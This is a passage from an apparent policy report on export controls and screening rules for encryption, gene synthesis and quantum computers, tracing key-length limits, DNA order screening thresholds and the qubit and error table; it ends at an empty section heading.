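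By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under this scheme and raised concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. This may mean that the research was mostly harmless, or that researchers had not submitted their most sensitive papers. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, but the most important paper in the field had been published several years before the scheme began. Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had enough expertise to judge them.

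### Key length as a threshold

By the 1990s software companies wanted to sell encryption around the world, and officials chose key length as the threshold for restricting products. Before 1996 the State Department controlled encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*.

An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key until the message makes sense, which cryptographers call a brute-force search. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and on average the eavesdropper finds the right one after trying half of them. Each added bit doubles the work:

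- A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values.
- A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many (2¹⁶), or about 72,000 trillion.
- A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is 2⁷² times as many as a 56-bit key.

In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, seven cryptographers (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) calculated how long it would take to search for a key with the hardware of the time. A programmable chip on a $400 circuit board could test 30 million keys a second, so it could try half of all 40-bit keys in about five hours. Trying half of all 56-bit keys would take the same board about 38 years, but a buyer with $10,000 could run 25 boards and finish in a year and a half. An intelligence agency with $300 million to spend on custom chips could finish in 12 seconds. At the same speed, the agency would need nearly two quadrillion years for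 a 128-bit key.

Strong encryption took hardly any more computing than weak encryption, so a company saved almost nothing by selling 40-bit products and had little reason to sell them except the export rules.

Key length was in some ways an unusually good proxy. Anyone could check it, and for a well-designed cipher it determined how much work it would take to try every key. But the officials wanted keys that the NSA could break and other eavesdroppers could not, which was possible only while the NSA was far ahead of everyone else in computing power. In 1996 a 56-bit key could still keep out a thief with $10,000, but not a large company. A 40-bit key could no longer keep out either.

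Several groups demonstrated this in public by solving challenges set by a programmer, Hal Finney, and the security company RSA. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, collected the results:

| Challenge issued | Key length | Time to find the key | Who searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 40 bits | 8 days | French researchers with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers |
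| August 1995 | 40 bits | 32 hours | About 200 volunteers |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | 3.5 hours | A Berkeley graduate student with about 250 idle machines |
| January 1997 | 56 bits | About 90 days | Volunteers, with up to 14,000 machines in one day |
| January 1998 | 56 bits | 39 days | Volunteers |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | 22 hours | The same machine, with volunteers |

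The student was Ian Goldberg, and the message he decrypted read "This is why you should use a longer key." In *Last nail for US crypto export policy*, Goldberg (1997) pointed out that many universities and companies could gather as much computing power as he had used.

The times depend partly on luck, because a search can find the key early, but the speeds show the same trend. Searches of the 56-bit cipher, the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), averaged 4.8 billion keys a second in 1997 and 199 billion in January 1999, a 41-fold increase in less than two years. Blaze and colleagues had assumed that computing power at a given price doubled every 18 months, which would have accounted for little more than a doubling. Most of the increase came from volunteers who learned to pool their computers over the internet and from engineers who built specialised hardware.

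The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built the purpose-built machine for less than $250,000 to refute official claims that breaking DES would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks. It published the design only as a printed book, because the export rules might have made it a crime to put the design on the internet. The result did not greatly surprise specialists. In 1977, the year the government adopted the standard, Diffie and Hellman had sketched a $20 million machine that could find a DES key in a day. In the January 1999 challenge, EFF and the volunteers searched more than 240 billion keys a second at their fastest (EFF, 1999).

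The export rule changed more slowly than code-breaking improved. In late 1996 the government agreed to let companies export 56-bit products under certain conditions, and volunteers found a 56-bit key the following year. In 1998 the EFF machine found one in 56 hours. The government dropped the main condition five months later, at the end of the year.

A government can plan for this ageing. If computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, a key loses about two-thirds of a bit of strength a year, or 13.3 bits over 20 years. Blaze and colleagues rounded this up to 14. They considered 75 bits the minimum in 1996 and recommended at least 90 for systems that had to stay secure for 20 years. But such planning would not have helped American officials, because any key long enough to protect their exporters' customers from criminals for 20 years was also long enough to keep the NSA out.

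### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration tried to resolve this conflict in April 1993 by proposing the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones. The NSA designed its cipher, which used an 80-bit key. Each chip would have its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it, releasing the halves to investigators with legal authority to listen in. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, a Clipper phone would resist criminals and foreign spies but not the American government, however fast computers became.

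The government could not compel anyone to use the Clipper chip. Froomkin's *It Came From Planet Clipper* notes that there were no legal controls on making or using strong encryption inside the United States, so officials relied on federal purchasing and the promise of easier exports. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access while keeping the encryption. Few people bought the phones that contained the chip. Foreign customers had reason not to, since American officials would hold the keys.

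Officials kept the idea of key escrow but renamed it key recovery. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which made it a dual-use item instead of a munition. Under the new rules, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted plans to develop products with key recovery. They could also export products that already had key recovery, with keys of any length, after a single review.

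The policy hurt sales even of products without key recovery. In September 1998 a working group of a presidential advisory panel on encryption exports reported that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door. The panel included industry members, who had an interest in this conclusion, but foreign companies did use the argument in their marketing. The German company Utimaco guaranteed that its products were free of any national key-deposit requirement, and the Estonian company Cybernetica advertised long keys and no back doors.

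### Code in court

Programmers can write a cipher in a page or two of source code, and several went to court over whether the government could require a licence to publish it. Philip Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in it. The department ruled that the book was in the public domain and outside its jurisdiction, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. Karn sued. The distinction made some practical sense because a disk saves the buyer from typing, but a foreign reader could get the same result by scanning or retyping the printed code.

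Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In December she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because it set no firm deadline for decisions and provided no court review of refusals. Licensing moved to the Commerce Department that same month, and in 1997 the judge reached the same conclusion about the Commerce rules.

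In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court agreed, two to one. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court never took up the question, so these rulings establish that code can be protected speech but don't settle how far the government may restrict its export. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers the litigation and the history of the rules.

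The Commerce Department published its new rules on 14 January 2000, allowing companies to export retail encryption products of any key length to most of the world after a technical review. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government kept that advance review, reports from exporters after sale, and the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". Officials gave up most of their power to refuse sales but could still see what companies were selling.

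It is hard to say why officials gave way. They announced the change in September 1999, four months after the appeals ruling. By then, committees in both houses of Congress had approved bills to loosen the controls. Industry had been complaining for years, and its witnesses were now telling Congress that 128-bit encryption was the worldwide standard, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

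### Foreign products

The industry's main evidence was a survey of encryption products made outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries, led by Britain with 139 and Germany with 104. The countries also included Russia and Iran. An earlier version of the survey had counted 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997.

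At least 167 of the products used ciphers with keys longer than DES, such as IDEA, a Swiss design with a 128-bit key. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average. They also found that some American companies had bought or financed foreign firms and left the engineers abroad, which let those companies ship from countries with looser rules.

The clearest individual case is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. German banks could not get strong encryption in the Netscape and Microsoft browsers, so Brokat sold them software that added it. Within four years it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, according to the presidential panel's working group, whose findings Hoffman and colleagues reproduced. By then, encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. Brokat had used its first product to enter other markets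 for electronic commerce software, where American firms might otherwise have won the business.

This is good evidence that encryption products were available abroad, but weaker evidence that the controls caused it. Foreign companies would have written some encryption software anyway as the internet grew, and Hoffman and colleagues attribute much of the growth in communications products to new internet standards and online commerce. No survey could show how many of the 805 products would have existed without the American rules. The count may also have risen partly because existing products became easier to find. The researchers gathered the 149 additional products in three weeks, mostly by searching the web, and companies had been putting more of their catalogues online.

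A product count also doesn't measure sales. The survey's database listed 963 American products in December 1997, more than the foreign total. The Commerce Department and the NSA had reported in January 1996 that American software still dominated world markets, but they conceded that foreign products labeled as having strong encryption could hurt American sales even if they were less secure than claimed. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. The researchers presented their findings to Congress the day they published them. George Washington University's project page, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, describes the work as "arguably" leading to changes in the controls.

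Most of the new suppliers were in countries friendly to the United States, not in a rival country building what it could no longer buy. American controls had opened a market for companies in London, Munich and Tel Aviv, which could sell to anyone their governments allowed. The NSA won some help from those governments. McNamara (1999), testifying for the agency, pointed out that Wassenaar members had agreed unanimously in December 1998 to control strong encryption hardware and software. But Estonia, which was not yet a member, allowed Cybernetica to export strong products almost anywhere.

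The government's replacement for DES also came from abroad. When the government invited designs for a new standard in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from other countries. Two Belgians designed the winner, which is now used around the world.

### The case for delay

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded, after its committee spoke to senior officials, that one of the two main purposes of the controls was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world. Officials did not claim that they could stop it forever. The existence of 167 strong foreign products therefore doesn't prove that the controls failed. Their success at causing delay depended on how much of the world's traffic used strong encryption, and when.

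NSA officials thought the intelligence they would gain during the delay was very valuable. William P. Crowell, the agency's deputy director, told a House committee that analysis of foreign communications had helped to shorten global wars and avert regional ones (Crowell, 1997). He was opposing Representative Bob Goodlatte's bill to relax the controls. Froomkin describes a less obvious benefit. While few people used encryption, an encrypted message stood out and suggested that its sender had something to hide. Once everyone used it, analysts would find it harder to pick out the important messages, or even to track who was talking to whom.

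The controls do seem to have delayed the spread of strong encryption. American companies made most of the world's popular software, and what they shipped abroad had 40-bit keys or no encryption. Most users keep the default settings, so the limit determined the strength of ordinary traffic even in countries where better products were on sale. Commerce Department officials told Congress that they had heard predictions of ruinous losses since at least 1990 and that these had not come true. Some opponents of the controls also agreed that the government had held encryption back, and estimated the delay at more than 20 years.

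Twenty years is probably too long an estimate of the delay. There was little commercial demand for encryption before the web took off in the mid-1990s, so the rules could not have been delaying much. A better estimate is seven or eight years at most, from the early 1990s, when companies wanted to include strong encryption in mass-market software, to 2000.

The delay also did little against people who badly wanted to hide something. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached computers outside the United States. Anyone with a copy of a program can make another, and the same is true of the weights of an AI model. Federal investigators examined whether Zimmermann had broken the export law, but dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. Later versions of PGP used the 128-bit IDEA cipher, so from the early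 1990s a foreign government or criminal could have encryption that no brute-force search would break. Many other targets did not bother to use strong encryption. What the NSA learned from them is still mostly secret, and without that information nobody outside the government can tell whether the delay did more good than harm.

The controls did not apply to domestic sales, but Froomkin thought they probably slowed the spread of encryption in the United States as well. The Commerce and NSA study found the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. A company that wanted to sell strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad had to maintain two versions, and it was often simpler to sell the weak one to everybody.

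### Export-grade keys in 2015

Companies that did offer both strengths had to make them work together. An American website might have visitors with a full-strength browser and others with an export version, so engineers designed the protocols that secure web connections to let browser and server negotiate. Web protocols published in 1995, 1996 and 1999 all included "export-grade" modes, with 40-bit keys for the messages and 512-bit public keys for setting up the connection. (Public keys have to be longer because mathematicians know shortcuts for breaking them.)

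Websites no longer needed these export modes after 2000, but many operators left them on, partly because the usual advice was to support every option for old browsers. Meanwhile, breaking a 512-bit key became much easier. In 1999 it took researchers about seven months with 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer. By 2016 it cost about $100, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016).

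In March 2015 researchers in Paris announced a flaw, which they named FREAK, that allowed someone who could intercept a connection to force it down to the export-grade mode, even when both the browser and the server supported strong encryption. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet daily to see how many servers still accepted the weak keys:

| Servers accepting export-grade RSA keys | 3 March 2015 | 10 March 2015 |
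|---|---|---|
| Sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All servers offering secure web connections | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| The million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

Among sites with trusted certificates, the vulnerable share fell quickly because most of the vulnerable sites belonged to a few large content delivery networks, such as Akamai, which turned the old modes off. By March 2016 the share was 1.8 percent. The vulnerable sites had included those of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA, as well as the FBI's tip page, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015).

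A related flaw called Logjam, announced in May 2015, involved export-grade keys for the method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular domains, 3.4 percent of sites with trusted certificates and 14.8 percent of the mail servers they scanned were initially vulnerable. In March 2016 researchers announced a third flaw, DROWN, which exploited a protocol from 1995. It affected 33 percent of servers offering secure web connections, and 28 percent were still vulnerable more than three weeks later.

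These figures measure exposure, not how many people had data stolen. The export rules were only part of the cause. Programmers made mistakes in browsers, and operators had had 15 years to turn off modes nobody needed. But Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers drafted the 1996 protocol.

The controls harmed the NSA's work of protecting American communications, but not their main aim of letting it read foreign ones. A weak key left over in 2015 did nothing to protect the foreign messages that the NSA wanted to read in 1995. NSA officials had an early warning of the harm to American communications in 1982, when Wallerstein noted that American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications, that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with their data, and that too much secrecy about cryptography could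 therefore damage national security.

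## How are gene synthesis and the machines that do it controlled?

Gene synthesis means making DNA from a digital file. A researcher sends a company a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units (nucleotides) that make up DNA. The company builds short strands one nucleotide at a time, joins them into a longer one and mails it to the researcher. No one needs a sample of the organism the sequence came from. Vaccine developers, drug developers and university laboratories rely on the service.

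Scientists have made DNA this way for decades, but they have learned to make longer sequences and assemble them into genes, and even whole bacterial and viral genomes. Laboratories used to order these sequences online. Some now own a benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA on site from a file, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. This matters to regulators because a company can check an order before filling it, but no supplier checks what a laboratory makes on its own machine.

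### Why regulators compare orders with lists

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making poliovirus from published sequence data and synthetic DNA. The virus paralysed or killed mice. Virologists had known for 20 years that DNA copied from the polio genome was infectious, but the earlier work had started from the virus itself, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history by researchers at the think tank RAND. In 2018, a Canadian team reported making horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox whose genome specialists had thought too large to synthesise.

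These experiments showed that skilled virologists could make some viruses from data, but not how many other people could. Some biosecurity specialists argued that buying DNA was only the first step in a complicated process, and that the main barrier was still the need for practical skills that laboratory workers learn through experience and written instructions don't convey. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that there were many other ways to get a pathogen.

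The sequence is also hard to judge. Biologists know how DNA encodes proteins, but what a protein does in a living body depends on its shape, the rest of the organism and the host. A 2010 study by the US National Academies concluded that it was impossible at the time to predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. US guidance in 2023 still said that a full database of harmful sequences "may not yet exist". Regulators therefore use an order's similarity to the DNA of listed dangerous organisms as a proxy for harm.

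This proxy can flag harmless orders and miss harmful ones. Many of a listed pathogen's genes have nothing to do with disease, and a harmful gene may come from an organism on no list. Congress ran into the first problem in 2004, when it made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a sentence of 25 years to life. It defined the virus to include any virus with at least 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence. That arguably covered vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that they might commit a felony by filling an innocent order. A federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that Congress repeal the provision.

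### Export lists

Export controls on biology first covered organisms and toxins, and later their genes. The Australia Group, the export-control regime for chemical and biological weapons, keeps a shared list. The American version covers genes from listed agents that could give an organism the ability to cause disease or increase that ability. A company needs a licence to ship such a gene abroad, and the deemed-export rule also applies. Similar genes from unlisted organisms are not covered.

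The Australia Group later added the machines. The American entry, 2B352.j, covers nucleic acid assemblers and synthesisers that are at least partly automated and designed to make continuous strands longer than 1,500 nucleotides, with error rates below 5 percent in a single run. Three nucleotides specify one building block of a protein, so 1,500 are enough for a protein of 500 building blocks, which is longer than most. Together, the length and error limits are a proxy for the ability to make a whole working gene in one run.

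The length is easy to check, but the error rate is ambiguous, unlike key length in encryption. If 5 percent refers to single nucleotides, a 1,500-nucleotide strand could contain up to 75 mistakes and would probably be useless. If it refers to finished strands, at least 19 out of 20 must be perfect, which is a demanding standard.

In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry, 2D352, for software it had identified as an emerging technology under section 1758. The entry covers software that is for the listed machines and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The Bureau was concerned that someone with the machine and the software could produce a pathogen or toxin without acquiring a controlled organism or gene. Like the Bureau's other entries from those years, this one is narrow, and it excludes the general sequence-editing software that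 biologists everywhere use.

An export licence applies when a machine, a gene or a program leaves the country. It does not affect what a laboratory makes with a machine bought domestically, or help a seller judge an order for a sequence that isn't on any list. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, add that export controls and screening policies have developed separately, so a DNA company may have to work under two sets of rules that don't fit together.

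### Screening orders and customers

The American guidance of 2010 makes the seller responsible for screening orders. The company first confirms who the customer is and, for foreign orders, checks the name against lists of sanctioned buyers. Software then compares the DNA sequence with a public database of known sequences. It also compares the proteins the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can specify the same protein. If the closest match belongs to a listed agent and no harmless organism matches equally well, an employee asks the customer what the DNA is for. If the answer does not resolve the concern, the company contacts the FBI.

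The industry was already doing much of this screening. An American firm, Blue Heron, tested screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters, to a house in London, and found that many companies screened orders only sometimes or not at all. Companies in the United States and Germany then formed rival groups to write standards. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human reviewers with software that would check orders against a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences. This would have been quicker and cheaper, but critics said it would catch less, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months. Five firms then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept the human reviewers.

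The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued draft guidance in 2009 that covered only double-stranded DNA at least 200 nucleotides long. Some commenters said this limit was too low, and others said it had no scientific basis. HHS agreed that it was arbitrary. The final guidance asked companies to screen every order of double-stranded DNA, but kept 200 nucleotides as the minimum length of a sequence of concern that they should be able to detect within a longer order. It excluded oligonucleotides, which are short single strands, because building a pathogen from them was harder and screening would have been much harder for their makers.

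Later rules lowered the figure:

| Document | Shortest stretch to detect | Force |
|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | 200 nucleotides, double-stranded DNA only | Voluntary |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | 50 nucleotides, all DNA and RNA | Voluntary |
| White House framework, 2024 | 200 from April 2025, then 50 from October 2026 (planned) | Condition of federal research funding |
| White House policy, November 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Condition of federal research funding, with government testing |

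Regulators raised the threshold for encryption as computers improved, because longer keys became ordinary. They lowered it for DNA because laboratories had become better at working with short pieces and the software had improved. Most people who answered an HHS consultation in 2020 wanted a threshold of 40 to 50 nucleotides. A lower threshold makes it harder for the software to distinguish a dangerous organism from a harmless relative, because a stretch of 50 nucleotides specifies only 16 protein building blocks, while one of 200 specifies about 66.

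The 2023 guidance also asked companies to screen for any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, including those from unlisted agents. The April draft of the more cautious 2024 framework covered all sequences found only in a listed agent, but after users and companies complained, the final version in September kept only genes known to contribute to harm. That reduced false alarms, but the rule could flag only genes that scientists had already studied.

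Both HHS guidance documents were voluntary. An October 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, found that most companies complied anyway. It also pointed out that federal grantees bought so much of the DNA sold in the United States that a rule governing their purchases would give companies a strong incentive to comply. President Biden adopted the idea in an October 2023 executive order on AI. The resulting framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that declared that they screened. Companies could vouch for themselves because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not finished writing the technical standards when President Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025.

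On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to begin, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) notes that the order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, an estimated 25 percent of human-pathogen research in the United States. The replacement came 15 months after the deadline.

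### The rules at the end of 2026

The White House issued the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027. From then on, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS will publish the list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.

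To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has tested, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers with mock suspicious orders. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years over a violation, which can also count against the whole institution, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that campaigns for such rules.

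The policy's main improvement on the 2024 framework is that companies no longer attest to their own compliance. It also has stricter rules for benchtop machines, which must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Like the 2021 software entry, this rule accounts for machines being used far from their makers, but it requires a check each time somebody runs the machine, not just once at the border.

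Several groups are still outside the American rules:

- privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals
- suppliers that sell only to private customers
- owners of benchtop machines already in use, whose makers the policy encourages, but does not require, to offer trade-ins or buy-backs

The policy covers only federally funded customers, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), a legal survey, cites estimates that they make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Companies that serve both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* he hoped they would, and welcomed the policy, though he complained that some of its wording was vague. But someone who wants to do harm is unlikely to apply for a federal grant, so the customers the policy misses probably account for more of the risk than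 their numbers suggest.

Only Congress can bind the rest of the market. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen orders regardless of the customer. The House counterpart is H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the bills in its next session and tell the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year. The bills have unusual support for a regulation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, one of the letter's organisers.

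Other governments have weaker controls or have not finished adopting them. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. It asks sellers to keep records of orders for sequences of concern for at least three years, and to have customers update their details every 18 months. The European Commission proposed the strictest rule, the Biotech Act, in December 2025. It would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, and would also cover benchtop machines. Member states would audit the companies, and fines could reach 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. A New Zealand bill with a similar requirement has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China and India have no national screening rules.

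Private standards cover part of the gap. IGSC members, which include the large Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke, must screen every order, and they sell DNA from regulated pathogens only to laboratories doing legitimate research. The consortium's third protocol, of September 2024, requires members to keep screening results for eight years, while the American framework of the same month required only three. Two non-profit projects offer free screening software. SecureDNA, which began at MIT, encrypts both the orders and its database before comparing them, so that companies do not reveal their customers' designs and nobody can search the database for dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, founded in 2024, offers an open-source tool.

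By 2024, screening was common among major gene synthesis companies but inconsistent among smaller ones, according to Mehta and Hopkins. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa set a target of more than 80 percent of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests they think coverage is now well short of that.

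### AI-designed proteins

Comparing an order with a list works only if the dangerous protein resembles one on the list. AI tools for protein design can propose sequences that differ considerably from a natural protein but might do the same job. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and ran the sequences through several screening programs. Some programs missed many of the redesigned proteins. Detection improved greatly after the developers patched their software, but the patched programs still missed a few.

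The team never made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so the study did not establish how many would have worked. Its most encouraging result was that developers could fix much of the problem with a software update before anyone had shown that an attacker had exploited it. By contrast, the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to correct its entry on intrusion software.

Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four patched programs on short fragments of AI-redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. This is evidence for the new American limit, since it shows that at least some existing software can work at that length even on redesigned proteins. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still concluded that developers urgently need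 methods that rely less on resemblance.

Google DeepMind has proposed SynthID Bio, which puts a watermark into proteins designed by an AI tool so that screening companies could look for it. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that does not impair the protein's function. The watermark would show where a protein came from but not whether it was dangerous, and it depends on the makers of design tools choosing to use it. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to keep testing screening software against new designs. Regulators need a test they can repeat because a list of sequences, like a limit on computing speed, goes out of date.

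### False alarms, price and customers who go elsewhere

Screening raises the cost of every order to catch the rare dangerous one. Most of the expense comes from false alarms, because a trained person has to review each one and perhaps write to the customer. Companies told HHS in 2020 that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making oligonucleotides, since synthesis kept getting cheaper and expert staff did not. They also had trouble finding people qualified to judge the results. A company that screens carefully can therefore lose sales to one that doesn't, and the preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete at this disadvantage.

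Shorter limits probably make the problem of false alarms worse. In 2006 companies said they did not screen orders of fewer than 100 nucleotides because of false alarms, and the new limit is 50. Better software has reduced the problem since then, and the companies told HHS that the government could lower costs further by supplying an annotated database of the sequences to look for. The November policy gives NIST this job, but only if it has the money. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that it would, given how much NIST has to do in a short time.

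Fixed costs burden small companies most. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can comply more easily and may benefit from the rules, which would help explain why some support legislation. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* is more favourable, arguing that companies that meet the standard would gain an advantage while those that refused would lose the world's largest market. Both effects are likely. Small companies could reduce their costs by using outside screening services instead of building their own systems.

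A customer whom one company refuses may try another, and the IGSC wrote its common standard partly to discourage this. The problem resembles foreign availability in encryption, where the rules restricted American sellers and foreign sellers took the business. The American DNA policy instead restricts buyers, so a foreign company that refuses to screen loses its customers there. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of worldwide purchases at 30 to 40 percent, and estimate that a rule for the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. That estimate assumes that a supplier required to screen its American customers would screen all the others too. A supplier could instead screen only the Americans, although encryption companies that had to maintain two versions of their products often decided it was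 not worth the trouble.

Screening rules do not apply to someone who obtains a pathogen without ordering its DNA. Gronvall told *Science* that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural epidemic.

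## Why were quantum computers listed before they were useful?

The officials who wrote the quantum rules had no dangerous machine to use as a reference, whereas an official who screens a DNA order can compare it with the genome of a known pathogen. They picked two features that a laboratory can measure, the number of physical qubits and the C-NOT error, and combined them in an eight-row table. Eleven states then wrote nearly the same table into their own law.

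### Qubits and errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of both, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes. Two qubits have four amplitudes, three have eight, and *n* qubits have 2ⁿ. A quantum computer changes all the amplitudes together. Nguyen calls the common description of this as trying every answer at once a skewed understanding, because reading out the qubits gives only one result, which is random without a suitable algorithm. A good algorithm makes the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel out. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found one for factoring large numbers, and a big enough quantum computer could use it to break RSA encryption.

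A quantum computer runs an algorithm as a long series of basic operations called gates. One of them, the C-NOT gate, flips one qubit if another qubit is 1. Programmers can build any quantum computation from C-NOT gates and operations on single qubits, and the C-NOT usually fails more often. If it fails once in 1,000 times, a program with 1,000 C-NOT gates has a 37 percent chance of finishing without one failing. Factoring an encryption key that people use in practice would take billions of gates.

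Engineers therefore plan to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and to keep checking those for mistakes. For the most studied scheme, the surface code, physicists use this rule of thumb:

logical error ≈ 0.1 × (physical error ÷ 0.01)^((d + 1) ÷ 2)

A logical qubit takes 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, where *d* is the size of the code. With a physical error rate of 0.001 and *d* = 25, it needs 1,249 physical qubits and fails about once in 100 trillion rounds of checking. At an error rate of 0.005, the same reliability takes about 15,000 physical qubits. A designer can make up for worse gates by adding qubits, but only if the error rate is below 0.01.

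### The eight rows

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for any quantum computer that falls within one of the rows below. The last column, which is not part of the rule, gives the expected number of errors if every qubit takes part in one C-NOT gate, calculated for the smallest machine in the row with the highest error the row allows.

| Physical qubits | C-NOT error | Expected errors per round of gates |
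|---|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.0001 or less | 0.0017 |
| 100–199 | 0.001 or less | 0.05 |
| 200–349 | 0.002 or less | 0.2 |
| 350–499 | 0.003 or less | 0.5 |
| 500–699 | 0.004 or less | 1 |
| 700–1,099 | 0.005 or less | 1.8 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.006 or less | 3.3 |
| 2,000 or more | any | 10, if the error is 0.01 |

Only qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working" count. The computer must be able to set, operate and read each one, and to perform a two-qubit operation between any pair, directly or indirectly. The C-NOT error is averaged over neighbouring pairs, so a company cannot escape the rule by quoting its worst pair. The notes to the entry make clear that it also covers machines that compute with light, which may create their qubits as they run and then discard them.

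The entry exempts quantum annealers, whatever their qubit count. These machines solve optimisation problems by letting the qubits settle into a low-energy state. D-Wave has sold annealers with more than 4,000 qubits, but they cannot run Shor's algorithm.

### What the Bureau explained

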